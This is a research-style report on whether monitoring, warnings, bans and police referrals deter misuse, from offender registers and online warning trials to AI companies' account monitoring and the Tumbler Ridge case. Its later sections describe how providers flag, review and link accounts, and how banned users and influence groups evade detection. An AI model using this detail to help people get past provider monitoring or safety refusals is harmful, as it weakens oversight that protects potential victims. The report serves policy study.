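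Notification was also associated with fewer sex offences overall, but apparently not because registered offenders behaved better. Prescott and Rockoff could separate the effect on registered offenders from the effect on everyone else because registers varied in size. Massachusetts applied its registration law to convictions going back to 1981 and had nearly 8,000 people on its register when the law took effect. Michigan's law covered only new convictions and releases, so its register started empty. If notification reduces crime even when the register is empty, it must be deterring people who have not yet been convicted and who now face public exposure if they are.

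The benefit of notification shrank as registers grew. Prescott and Rockoff concluded that publication may make registered offenders more likely to reoffend, which they call a "relative utility effect". Someone whose neighbours know his record may lose his job, his home and most of his friends even if he never offends again, so he has less to lose by reoffending.

The *p* × *S* model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that being caught would cost a man the equivalent of $2,000 in formal punishment and $6,000 in lost work and reputation. If his chance of being caught is 20%, his expected cost is $1,600. Once the state publishes his record, he has lost the $6,000 whether or not he offends again, so his expected cost falls to $400. Police would have to catch him 80% of the time to bring it back to $1,600. Publication can therefore make him more likely to offend even if it also makes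 him easier to catch.

Earlier studies had mostly found no effect from registration or notification laws. Researchers in Washington and Iowa compared offenders released just before and just after the laws took effect and found no significant difference in new arrests for sex offences, though their samples were small. Later comparisons between states also found little effect on the total number of sex offences. Prescott and Rockoff attribute some of these findings to errors in the data. They and three earlier teams agreed on the exact start date of registration in only 12 of 51 jurisdictions. Utah's register opened in 1983, but other researchers had dated it to 1984, 1987 and 1996. Some researchers had also treated registration and notification as a single policy, which would hide effects in opposite directions.

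Their own evidence is indirect, because they inferred registered offenders' behaviour from total reported crimes without following individuals. Many victims never report a sex offence, and some may be even less willing to report a relative or friend if a conviction will put his name on a public list. Still, reported crimes, unlike arrests, don't rise just because detection improves. Their finding that registration works better than notification is plausible, but the earlier null results are a reason not to rely on the exact size of either effect.

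### What the successful programmes have in common

In the programmes that reduced reoffending, the authorities knew exactly who the offender was, he knew they were watching, and he still had something he could lose by reoffending. The table compares the programmes on these features.

| Programme | How the person knows | What a new offence or breach brings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish DNA database | Police take a sample from him | A charge and a likely conviction | 42% less reoffending in the first year |
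| GPS tags, thieves and robbers | He wears and charges the tag | Return to prison or a new conviction | 21% fewer people reoffend within a year |
| Curfew tags, community orders | He wears the tag at home | Breach proceedings in court | 23% fewer people reoffend while tagged |
| GPS tags, California sex offenders | He wears and charges the tag | Usually a return to custody | 46% fewer people arrested within a year |
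| Tags, domestic abusers | He wears the tag, if staff fit it in time | Sometimes only a written warning | No significant change |
| Register seen by police | He reports his own details | A faster visit from the police | Fewer reported offences against people he knows |
| Published register | His neighbours may tell him | Much of the harm comes even if he obeys the law | Possibly more reoffending |

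A fixed identity matters because it prevents a person from escaping monitoring by starting again with a clean record. Nobody in these studies could do that. A Danish burglar's DNA will still match if he moves to another city, whereas a banned user of an online service can often open a new account.

People in all these programmes could hardly forget that they were being watched. Someone who has to charge a tag every day probably thinks about his supervision more often than someone who accepted a privacy policy two years ago. The GPS scheme for thieves suggests that this awareness can reduce offending even when monitoring leads to few convictions. But the effect on the Danish men faded somewhat by the third year, and awareness may not last if being watched rarely has consequences.

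The consequence also has to depend on what the person does next. The published register doesn't meet this requirement because it punishes a man who stays out of trouble almost as much as one who doesn't. The domestic abuse scheme may not have met it either, because some people could breach their conditions with little punishment.

These features may not guarantee success. Hawaii's HOPE probation programme had all three, but the larger trial on the American mainland found no overall reduction in arrests. No study has varied one feature while keeping the others constant, so it is also unclear which matters most.

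## Do warnings and account bans deter misuse of ordinary online services?

Online warnings make some people turn back, at least temporarily. The effect of account bans is harder to judge because a banned person can return under a new name. The company or police unit monitoring an ordinary website may know nothing about a visitor except an IP address.

### Warnings before the act

Jeremy Prichard, a criminal law professor in Tasmania, and his colleagues built a working bodybuilding website and used social media advertising to bring young Australian men to it. The site carried a fake advertisement for pornography showing women just over the legal age, as a lawful stand-in for child abuse material. *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2022) describes how 419 men who clicked on the advertisement were randomly sent either straight to the fake pornography site's landing page or to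 one of four warnings first. The researchers then counted how many tried to enter the site. The men didn't know they were in an experiment.

Two more trials used the same approach. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022), the fake site offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* reused the site from the first trial to test messages that encouraged visitors to seek anonymous help.

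| Trial | What the visitor saw | Visitors | Turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site | No warning | 100 | 27% |
| "Barely legal" site | Viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 52% |
| "Barely legal" site | Harm to viewers, harm to victims, or police tracking | 220 | 38% or more |
| Image-sharing site | No warning | 102 | 40% |
| Image-sharing site | Sharing images of people who look under 18 is a crime | 177 | 57% |
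| Image-sharing site | The same text, with an animation | 249 | 62% |
| "Barely legal" site, later trial | No warning | 100 | About 25% |
| "Barely legal" site, later trial | One deterrent or two therapeutic messages | 374 | 53% to 65% |

Of the men who saw the arrest warning, 52% turned back, but about 27% would have done so without it. The warning therefore changed the decision of about 25 in every 100 men, or roughly a third of those who would otherwise have gone in. With about 100 men in each group, the true figure could be between 12 and 38 in 100. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated crime programmes, rates these warnings "Effective".

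It is less clear that fear of arrest turned visitors away, because the therapeutic messages kept out at least 53% of them. All four warnings in the first trial also opened with the statement that the women "may look younger" than they were, and no group saw that sentence alone. Some men may have turned back because a full-screen message interrupted or embarrassed them. The trials also don't show what the men did afterwards, since the researchers measured only a single click.

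### Warnings to people who have already broken in

The same kind of message had much less effect on computer intruders. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), David Maimon and colleagues connected vulnerable computers to the internet at a large American university and waited for people to break in by guessing passwords. A random selection of the machines displayed a notice that the owner monitored all use and could pass evidence of crime to the police.

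In the first of two experiments, which recorded 971 intrusions on 86 computers, a warning banner shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or come back less often. The second experiment, with 3,768 intrusions, had similar results. Criminologists call this "restrictive deterrence", meaning that people keep offending but change how they do it to lower their risk.

Two later trials found even less effect. In one, some of 660 compromised computers showed a message that the system was "under continuous surveillance". Intruders who saw it were as likely as the others to type commands and to return. In the other, with 502 computers, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the machine or changed file permissions. CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective".

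Several differences could explain why a warning turned back a quarter of the men on the bodybuilding site but almost none of the intruders. The intruders had already committed a crime when the banner appeared, whereas the men had only clicked on an advertisement. The decoy computers in the last trial rejected between 150 and 200 login attempts before letting anyone in, which suggests that software did much of the guessing, and a banner can't deter software. Human intruders may have been in other countries and thought an American university unlikely to find them. The trials can't separate these explanations. If timing matters, a warning should work better at a user's first doubtful request than after an hour of successful misuse.

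### Warnings on search engines and pornography sites

Companies have since shown tens of millions of warnings about child abuse material. According to Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted*, Google, TikTok and OpenAI are among the companies using messages from one British charity. Almost 700,000 people have clicked through to the charity's support service, about one click for every 100 warnings.

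The largest fall in searches came when warnings were combined with blocking. In November 2013, Google and Microsoft announced that they were removing abuse images from their indexes, filtering results and showing warnings. Searches for such material on their engines fell by 67% in a year, while The Independent reported no fall on Yandex, a rival without similar controls. Yandex is a useful comparison, but it is unclear how much of the 67% fall came from deterrence rather than from there being little left to find.

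Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, isolated the effect of the wording. Until February 2025, Google's message mostly covered where to report illegal images. The new message kept the legal warning, stressed the consequences of searching and put confidential help first. The researchers, some of them Google staff, compared how the share of sessions with a repeated search changed across about 697,000 search sessions from nine countries that received the new message and 372,000 from five countries where Google showed no message.

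After the switch, that share fell 3.8 percentage points more in the nine countries than the trend in the other five would predict (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). With only European countries, the difference was 5.6 points. A third comparison, between languages within the same countries, failed a statistical check, so the researchers did not use it. The result shows that a better warning works slightly better than a worse one, but not how well either works compared with no warning. Someone who stopped and then tried again the next day would also count as deterred.

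The evaluation of warnings on Pornhub's British site has the opposite problem, because its numbers are large but there is nothing to compare them with. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covered 2.18 million sessions that triggered at least one warning. Almost 82% triggered only one. In 5,637 sessions, fewer than three in every thousand, the user kept searching despite the warnings.

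The data begin after Pornhub introduced the warning, so there is no record of how often people searched only once before then, and we can't tell how many of the 82% who did so afterwards were deterred by it. Some of the terms that triggered the warning were ambiguous, and a person who typed one by chance had no reason to type it again. The sessions also rely on a browser cookie, so someone who deleted it or used private browsing would appear as a new visitor.

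The addition and temporary removal of a simple chatbot that directed people to help provide a better test. In July 2021, when the site showed only the warning, 0.101% of searches triggered it. The figure was 0.080% a year later, with the chatbot running, and 0.0875% in July 2023, when the company switched the chatbot off for about a month. The rise after the removal is harder to explain by a general downward trend, although the company had also reworded the warning twice in the preceding weeks.

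### Police action against attack-for-hire services

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called "booters" sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Buying an attack is illegal in most countries, but many customers think it is legal.

Researchers can measure this crime unusually well by running decoy machines that the attack services try to use and that record each victim's address. The resulting count doesn't depend on how many offenders the police catch, unlike an AI company's ban totals, which are hard to interpret because they depend on how many misusers the company catches. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, used five years of these records to look for effects of police action up to 2019. Vu, Kristoff and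 colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied a larger campaign that began in December 2022.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Large hacking forum closes its booter section after a call from the FBI, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to a large booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of one large booter, with arrests, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
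| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20% to 40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear fall | None |

The earlier figures probably overstate the effect of police action somewhat. Collier and colleagues identified periods when attacks dropped well below the expected level and then matched them to events. With enough events in the news, a dip is likely to have one nearby. They found no consistent effect from publicised court cases, even though two sentencings appear in the table. The Cambridge researchers later wrote, in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, that activity took about six weeks to recover after the 2018 seizures, not ten. The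 fall after December 2022 may partly reflect Christmas, since attacks had also dropped in some datasets the year before.

Seizures can also provoke people. After Dutch police led the action of April 2018, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in reprisal.

Many of the seized services came back quickly. After the first wave of the later campaign, 25 of the 48 seized booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 from the second wave returned, typically within two days. Some operators had prepared for this. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter that had registered a replacement address six months before the 2018 seizures. Three days after the seizures, that address was among the world's million most visited sites. The new addresses in Vu and colleagues' data drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, yet the number of attacks recovered, so customers must have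 found other suppliers or other methods.

The cheapest measure, an advertising campaign by Britain's National Crime Agency, may have come closest to pure deterrence. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British addresses had been growing throughout 2017 but stopped growing while the advertisements ran. Attacks on American addresses grew faster than before.

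The advertisements took no service offline, so any effect had to come from people reading them. They may have worked as much by correcting customers who thought the attacks were legal as by frightening anyone. The effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended, and similar advertisements in other European countries had mixed results. The evidence for the effect rests on one comparison between two countries, which assumes that people mostly attack targets in their own country.

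The National Crime Agency has since tried to make the risk of being caught seem larger than arrests alone could. It set up fake booters that let customers register, then warned them that police ran the site. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, though most of the traffic lasted only about a week. The agency reported that when it shut down another booter, its message to users included the line "We are watching you. Is it worth it?" Vu and colleagues found a few forum posts warning others about the fake sites, and more fear of arrest than in discussions five years earlier. Beliefs about the risk seem to have changed, but the number of attacks returned to its old level.

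### Strikes and removed posts

Large platforms usually increase penalties for repeat violations. YouTube normally issues a warning for the first violation and "strikes" for later ones, and closes a channel after three strikes within 90 days. YouTube said in 2019 that 94% of users who received a first strike never received a second, and in 2023 that more than 80% of those it warned never broke its rules again. Meta said in 2023 that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not violate its policies again in the next 60 days. Meta cited this as a reason to explain early violations to users and delay most restrictions until about the seventh violation.

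These figures have no comparison group. A person who posts something forbidden by accident would probably not repeat it even without a warning. The figures also count only violations the platform detects. If every warned user broke the rules twice more and the platform caught one violation in ten, about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) would escape detection both times. The company could then truthfully report that about 80% had no further violation on record, although nobody had stopped.

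Academic studies have found ways around the missing comparison. Kumar Bhargav Srinivasan and colleagues studied ChangeMyView, a strictly moderated debating forum on Reddit, where some users kept posting after breaking a rule but before their comment was removed. They used these posts to see how users behaved before anyone had told them about the violation. Removal reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but the researchers found no evidence that it improved users' behaviour in other ways.

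Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West examined 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software deletes a comment when its score for rule-breaking passes a threshold, so they could compare comments just above the threshold with nearly identical ones just below it. Deletion reduced later rule-breaking in short threads, and its effect on the commenter's rule-breaking lasted longer than its effect on how much they commented. Hiding a comment made little difference. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues found in 32 million Reddit posts that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. This evidence is weaker because moderators may give explanations more often to users who seem willing to listen.

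These sanctions are mild and quickly follow the violation, often with a reason. Judge Alm also tried to give probationers in Hawaii fast, mild and predictable responses. But the people in these studies were mostly breaking rules for online conversation, and few had much to gain by continuing.

### Returning after a ban

Wikipedia has the most detailed record of people who return after a ban. Its volunteers investigate editors suspected of running several accounts and publish the results. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) identifies 8,551 cases in these records in which a banned person opened a new account and Wikipedia later banned that account too.

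Half of the banned users' new accounts appeared within about five days. They typically survived for three and a half days, against 18 days for the original account, and made more edits per day. But 31.8% of the new accounts outlasted the old ones. The owners of these accounts tended to choose less similar usernames and to swear less, while still editing many of the same pages. They had apparently learned from the ban what to hide.

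The study doesn't measure what share of banned people return, or how many of those Wikipedia catches, because unidentified evaders are not in its data. The 31.8% therefore probably understates how often evaders succeed. The only figure for the share caught comes from Reddit, which says its moderators identify about 10% of ban evaders, as Niverthi and colleagues report. Those moderators are volunteers who can't see users' IP addresses, so the company itself, or an AI provider with payment details, could do better.

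Software may help detect people who return after a ban. Niverthi and colleagues trained simple statistical models on editing patterns and writing style, ignoring usernames because they are easy to change. After a new account's first three edits, a model scored a real evader's account above a harmless editor's 85% of the time. Predicting at the time of a ban whether the person would come back was harder, at 78%. Evaders' writing resembled their earlier writing, though a careful person can change his style.

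### Casual and committed violators

Many platforms assume that most violators are casual and stop after one notice, while a small committed group continues. At first sight, the data fit this assumption. Among the Pornhub sessions, a large group had one warning and a tiny group persisted. On Wikipedia, people who later evaded a ban had typically been active for 18 days before it, compared with about four hours for other banned users. The December 2022 seizures drove about half of the targeted booters out of business, and all of the survivors that were seized again returned.

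However, the same pattern would appear if warnings did nothing. Suppose that 80 of 100 violators are casual, with a 10% chance of offending again, and 20 are committed, with a 90% chance. Without any warning, 8 casual and 18 committed violators would offend again, so 74% would stop after one offence. About 17 of the 26 repeat offenders, or 65%, would offend a third time. If the platform sent a notice after each offence, about three-quarters of violators would stop after the first notice and only about a third of the rest after the second, even if the notices had no effect. The company figures support the claim that there are two kinds of violator, but not the claim that the notice made the casual ones stop.

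The experiments support the second claim better. Because the decoy trials used random assignment, they showed that a warning turns back some people who would otherwise have continued. Most of these people were probably casual, since they had come to a fitness site and clicked on an advertisement.

Evidence on committed offenders is thinner. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most of the offenders interviewed had never seen a deterrence message, and those who had seen one online closed the page or ignored it. One remembered a message about illegal images and said, "I carried on." But interviews with offenders leave out anyone whom a warning stopped, so they would make even an effective warning look ineffective.

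People who look for abuse material on the dark web are presumably more committed than the average Google user who triggers a warning, but they clicked on links to help at a much higher rate. On Ahmia, a dark web search engine, 12% of warnings led to such a click, according to Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways*, and the rate rose from about 9% to 16% after a redesign. On Google, the rate was 0.73% of sessions. Some of the gap exists because Google's figure includes people who were following a news story and didn't need help. A click also doesn't show that the person stopped looking for abuse material.

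The trial most relevant to known high-risk users took place on a platform run by the Japanese company CyberAgent. In *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, researchers scored players for their risk of involvement in sexual grooming, as perpetrators or victims, then randomly chose which high-risk players would receive warnings and advice. The messages reduced risk among female players, but the researchers drew no such conclusion about male players. Because the score combined offending with victimhood, the improvement may mostly mean that women and girls protected themselves better.

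Whether people stop or carry on may depend on how easily they can open a second account, as well as on their commitment. Denmark's DNA database also deterred men with earlier charges, who could not evade it that way.

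## What happens when AI companies monitor and ban accounts?

People banned from an AI service can often open another account. Companies therefore review an account's whole history as well as single requests, try to recognise people who return, and in rare cases report a user to the police. They explain these steps fairly well in public, but leave out most of the numbers needed to judge whether the steps deter anyone.

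### From a flagged message to a closed account

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest description of how a company monitors and bans accounts, though it mainly covers the use of ChatGPT for violence. As a first safeguard, OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for tactics or instructions that would help someone commit violence. A refusal involves no staff and leaves the account open, so the user can ask again.

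Software also scans what people write and how they use the service. It includes classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "threat" and "fiction". OpenAI also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which converts a known illegal image into a short code and looks for the same code among uploads. Hash matching finds only images that someone has already identified.

Some misuse becomes visible only over time. A request to translate a flirtatious message is harmless by itself, but an account that makes 300 such requests a day for different recipients looks like a romance scam. OpenAI's reviewers therefore consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Anthropic's account-wide thresholds for API customers serve the same purpose. Google keeps the data for at most 55 days, so its reviewers presumably can't look back further than that.

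At OpenAI, a trained reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can dismiss it, decide that the user broke the rules, or refer it for closer review. Once staff confirm an offence that deserves a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Banned users can appeal.

Staff investigate a few cases more deeply, rating the danger against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. US law requires the company to report child abuse material whether or not it sees such a risk.

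A police referral is much worse for a user than a ban, so it can add more to the user's expected loss even if it is rare. Suppose a company's software flags half of the people who plan a crime with its chatbot, reviewers confirm 80% of those flags and ban the users, and the company refers one banned user in 100 to the police. Someone planning a crime then has a 40% chance of a ban and a 0.4% chance of a referral. If losing the account is as bad for him as losing $50, and a police investigation is as bad as losing $20,000, the ban adds $20 to his expected loss and the referral adds $80.

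In Becker's model, most of the deterrence therefore comes from the rare referral. Real people may respond differently. A 0.4% risk is far below the 30% threshold that Tyler cites, though people who overestimate rare events might still fear it. Either way, referrals can deter only users who know that they happen.

### What users know about the monitoring

In August 2025, amid press reports linking ChatGPT to violent incidents, OpenAI said in a post that it sends some conversations to human reviewers. Gizmodo noted that the company could report a person to the police if a reviewer decided that they posed an imminent threat to others. Its April 2026 description is longer and covers a broader rule for referrals. Readers of either one learn that software scans conversations and that staff may read them.

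Most users have probably read neither. Those who have still don't know how strong a signal must be before a person looks at it, or how many flagged users the company bans. There are good reasons to keep this vague, since exact thresholds would help people stay just below them and the uncertainty might itself be a deterrent, as Loughran and colleagues suggest. Anthropic is less open about the final stage, reporting users to the police. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a consultant's blog post (Brinsa, 2026), the company reported two users within six weeks, one of them over alleged threats against its chief executive, and has published no threshold for doing so.

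Users who never read policies can still learn from what happens in the chat. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. In a November 2026 post, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI also introduced messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help.

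These measures reach people quickly, as the warnings in the bodybuilding-site trials and Judge Alm's sanctions in Hawaii did. When a chat ends in the middle of a threat, the user knows at once that the threat was detected, whereas a ban may come after days of review. But the user doesn't learn whether a person has read the conversation, and may conclude that only a program is monitoring it.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents who have linked accounts with a teenager if it closes the teenager's account over violence. The teenager can then face a parent's disapproval even after opening a new account. This deterrent doesn't apply to anonymous adults.

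### The account closed before the Tumbler Ridge attack

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a young resident of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Staff closed the account but didn't refer it to the police because, as O'Leary wrote to Canada's AI minister, they saw no "credible and imminent planning". CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that staff had considered a referral.

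On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second ChatGPT account and reported it to them. The company's system for recognising people who open new accounts after a ban for violence had missed it.

O'Leary's letter doesn't give the date the attacker opened the second account. Press reports describe the account as a way around the ban. If it already existed in June 2025, OpenAI failed to link two active accounts; otherwise, it failed to recognise a returning user. Staff found the account once they had a name, which suggests that it held enough information to identify its owner.

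The ban failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT because the second account still worked, and it didn't deter the attacker from using the service. This is only one case, and other people whom OpenAI banned in the same month may have stopped for good. Nobody can say what the attacker would have done without the ban.

The ban may also have made the danger harder to see. When a flagged account stays open, a reviewer can compare each new message with earlier ones. If the company closes it and the user opens a second account that the company doesn't recognise, the software has to detect the same person again without that history. A company that closes an account without telling anyone loses its best view of the user, and the closure achieves little if the user can come back.

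It is unclear whether a referral from OpenAI in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Police had already had contact with the attacker several times and had detained the attacker under the province's Mental Health Act more than once. A referral might have given them the information they needed to intervene, or it might have added little to what they knew.

OpenAI would now refer this account under looser criteria, which let staff report a user who has not mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack if they still see a risk of imminent violence. The company began revising its criteria several months before O'Leary's letter, so apparently before the attack. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that staff had closed under the old criteria. Such a review might have brought this account to the attention of the police. A company that lowers its threshold for referrals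 could also apply the new threshold to its most serious past bans.

OpenAI also promised the Canadian government that it would give the police a direct point of contact, regularly reassess the thresholds in its automated systems, and improve how it detects violators who return, starting with those who pose the greatest risk.

### Lawsuits, a bill and 200 referrals

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September. They argue that the company should have called the police when it closed the account, The New York Times (2026) reported. Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Eby later accused the company of walking away from mediation, according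 to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

The province filed its own suit in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. It alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that no court had tested the allegations and that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat records. A week before the province sued, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the other claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental health treatment and gun laws.

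Canada's government has responded more slowly. In June it introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general thought the bill fell short, and in September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI. Days later, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall. It was not clear whether he meant the existing bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

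All of this puts pressure on companies and affects users only indirectly. If the plaintiffs win, a provider that stays silent about a dangerous user will face a large cost, so providers will have good reason to refer more people, including some harmless ones.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. Without an earlier figure, the number can't show whether monitoring deters misuse. Because OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referral, referrals could also have risen even if fewer people were making threats.

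As evidence that referrals help, OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases, a cyberstalking case in Florida and the arrest of a farmer in Brazil. The farmer was accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation.

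IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today reporting, describes a Florida case that may be the same one. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT he planned to kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. When sheriff's deputies contacted the woman, they learned he had been harassing her by phone and on social media. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation.

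In both cases monitoring detected the men's plans but had not deterred them, since each apparently wrote about his plans for about two months. The police had something to act on because each man wrote so freely. The Florida man is also a public example of someone who lost far more than an account. If other users hear about him, some may drop their plans, while others may keep them and stop writing about them. Referrals could then fall in the next quarter for either reason.

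OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC over child abuse material for the first half of 2026. That is about 300 times as many per quarter as the referrals over violence, though OpenAI explained in its figures for 2025 that several reports can concern one user. In the same six months, governments asked the company 146 times for the content of users' accounts and 620 times for other data, and made 28 emergency requests. Police can therefore obtain a user's conversations through an ordinary investigation even if the company's software never flags that user.

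More figures should appear in OpenAI's Community Safety Report, which the company has promised to publish every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. It has not committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of chats that ChatGPT ended, or referrals by country.

### Groups that came back

OpenAI has published reports on organised misuse since early 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts that seemed to work together, mostly by closing the accounts. The reports help show how scammers and propagandists use AI, but they can include cases of banned users returning only if OpenAI caught them.

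In October 2025 OpenAI described "recidivism" by a propaganda operation that probably came from Russia. The group had returned to ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, which it apparently meant to make with other companies' models. Earlier action against the group had neither kept it out nor deterred it from returning.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user still had it edit status reports on the wider effort, and these reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The effort seemed to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on many platforms. Losing one ChatGPT account matters little to an organisation of that size, and a ban from an American company carries no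 threat of arrest.

Scammers in Cambodia appear repeatedly in OpenAI's reports. Its first published scam case, in early 2025, involved a criminal operation there. The October 2025 report included a crime network apparently based there, and the February 2026 report added two more that very likely were too. One of these two posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men and was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts in the Cambodian town of Poipet and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

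These cases may all involve different groups, so we can't calculate a return rate from them. But some scammers in Cambodia were still using ChatGPT after a year and a half of published bans. A few workers seem not to have worried about monitoring at all, since they gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

That kind of carelessness makes scammers easier for OpenAI to catch and provides most of the evidence about what they did. The company acknowledges that its main source on the scale of these scams is what the scammers typed. More cautious groups would be harder to detect and describe, so the published cases probably overrepresent people who never thought about being watched.

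Other operators did think about enforcement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. Operators in one cluster used ChatGPT to polish work reports on how to run fake social media accounts, including how to anticipate enforcement on Facebook. They had evidently noticed that platforms close fake accounts and planned around it, which looks like restrictive deterrence, as with Maimon's intruders. Yet they put the plans into ChatGPT, where OpenAI could read them. Either they feared Facebook's monitoring more than OpenAI's, or losing a ChatGPT account mattered less to them.

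Groups that misuse models sometimes disguise themselves for reasons other than monitoring. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a Russian cluster of accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The group hid its Russian origin, but it would have needed to do that to persuade its readers even without monitoring.

Even a well-resourced company can struggle to tell whether a group has returned. An X account that posted cartoons from the second Chinese cluster had also shared images from an operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2025, but OpenAI considered this too little to prove that the two were connected. If the same people ran both, they had returned within months, but if not, counting them would overstate the return rate. When reports name a dozen groups a year, a handful of such judgements would greatly change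 that rate.

### What a count of bans leaves out

Even a complete count of bans would not reveal how many people a company had deterred. Suppose it bans 1,000 people for serious misuse. After each ban a person returns with probability *r*, and the company catches each new account with probability *c*. Anyone it doesn't catch keeps using the service. Then

bans per person = 1 ÷ (1 − *r* × *c*)

people still active per person banned = *r* × (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *r* × *c*)

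The table applies these formulas to the 1,000 people.

| Chance of returning after each ban | Chance that the company catches a new account | Total bans | People still misusing the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 90% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 1,333 | 333 |
| 50% | 90% | 1,818 | 91 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same number of bans, but the company stops nobody in the first and more than 900 people in the last. In the second row, it bans five times as many accounts as in the first, and everyone still ends up with a working account. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 could come from a situation like any of these.

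It would be more informative to know what share of banned people return, how long they wait, and how many times each of them tries. The share who return comes closest to measuring whether bans work, though it doesn't separate people who stay away out of fear from those who can't be bothered to return or have moved to another service. The number of attempts per person would show whether a large total comes from many casual violators or a few persistent ones.

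A ban might only delay a user's return. If a sterner ban notice raised the typical wait from about five days, as on Wikipedia, to 60, a company that checked after a month would think the notice had stopped users from returning. Companies should therefore follow each group of banned users for a fixed period, such as a year, and report how many had returned after a week, a month and so on.

All three figures include only the returns that a company recognises. As with recorded scams, better account linking can therefore raise the recorded return rate even while fewer people come back.

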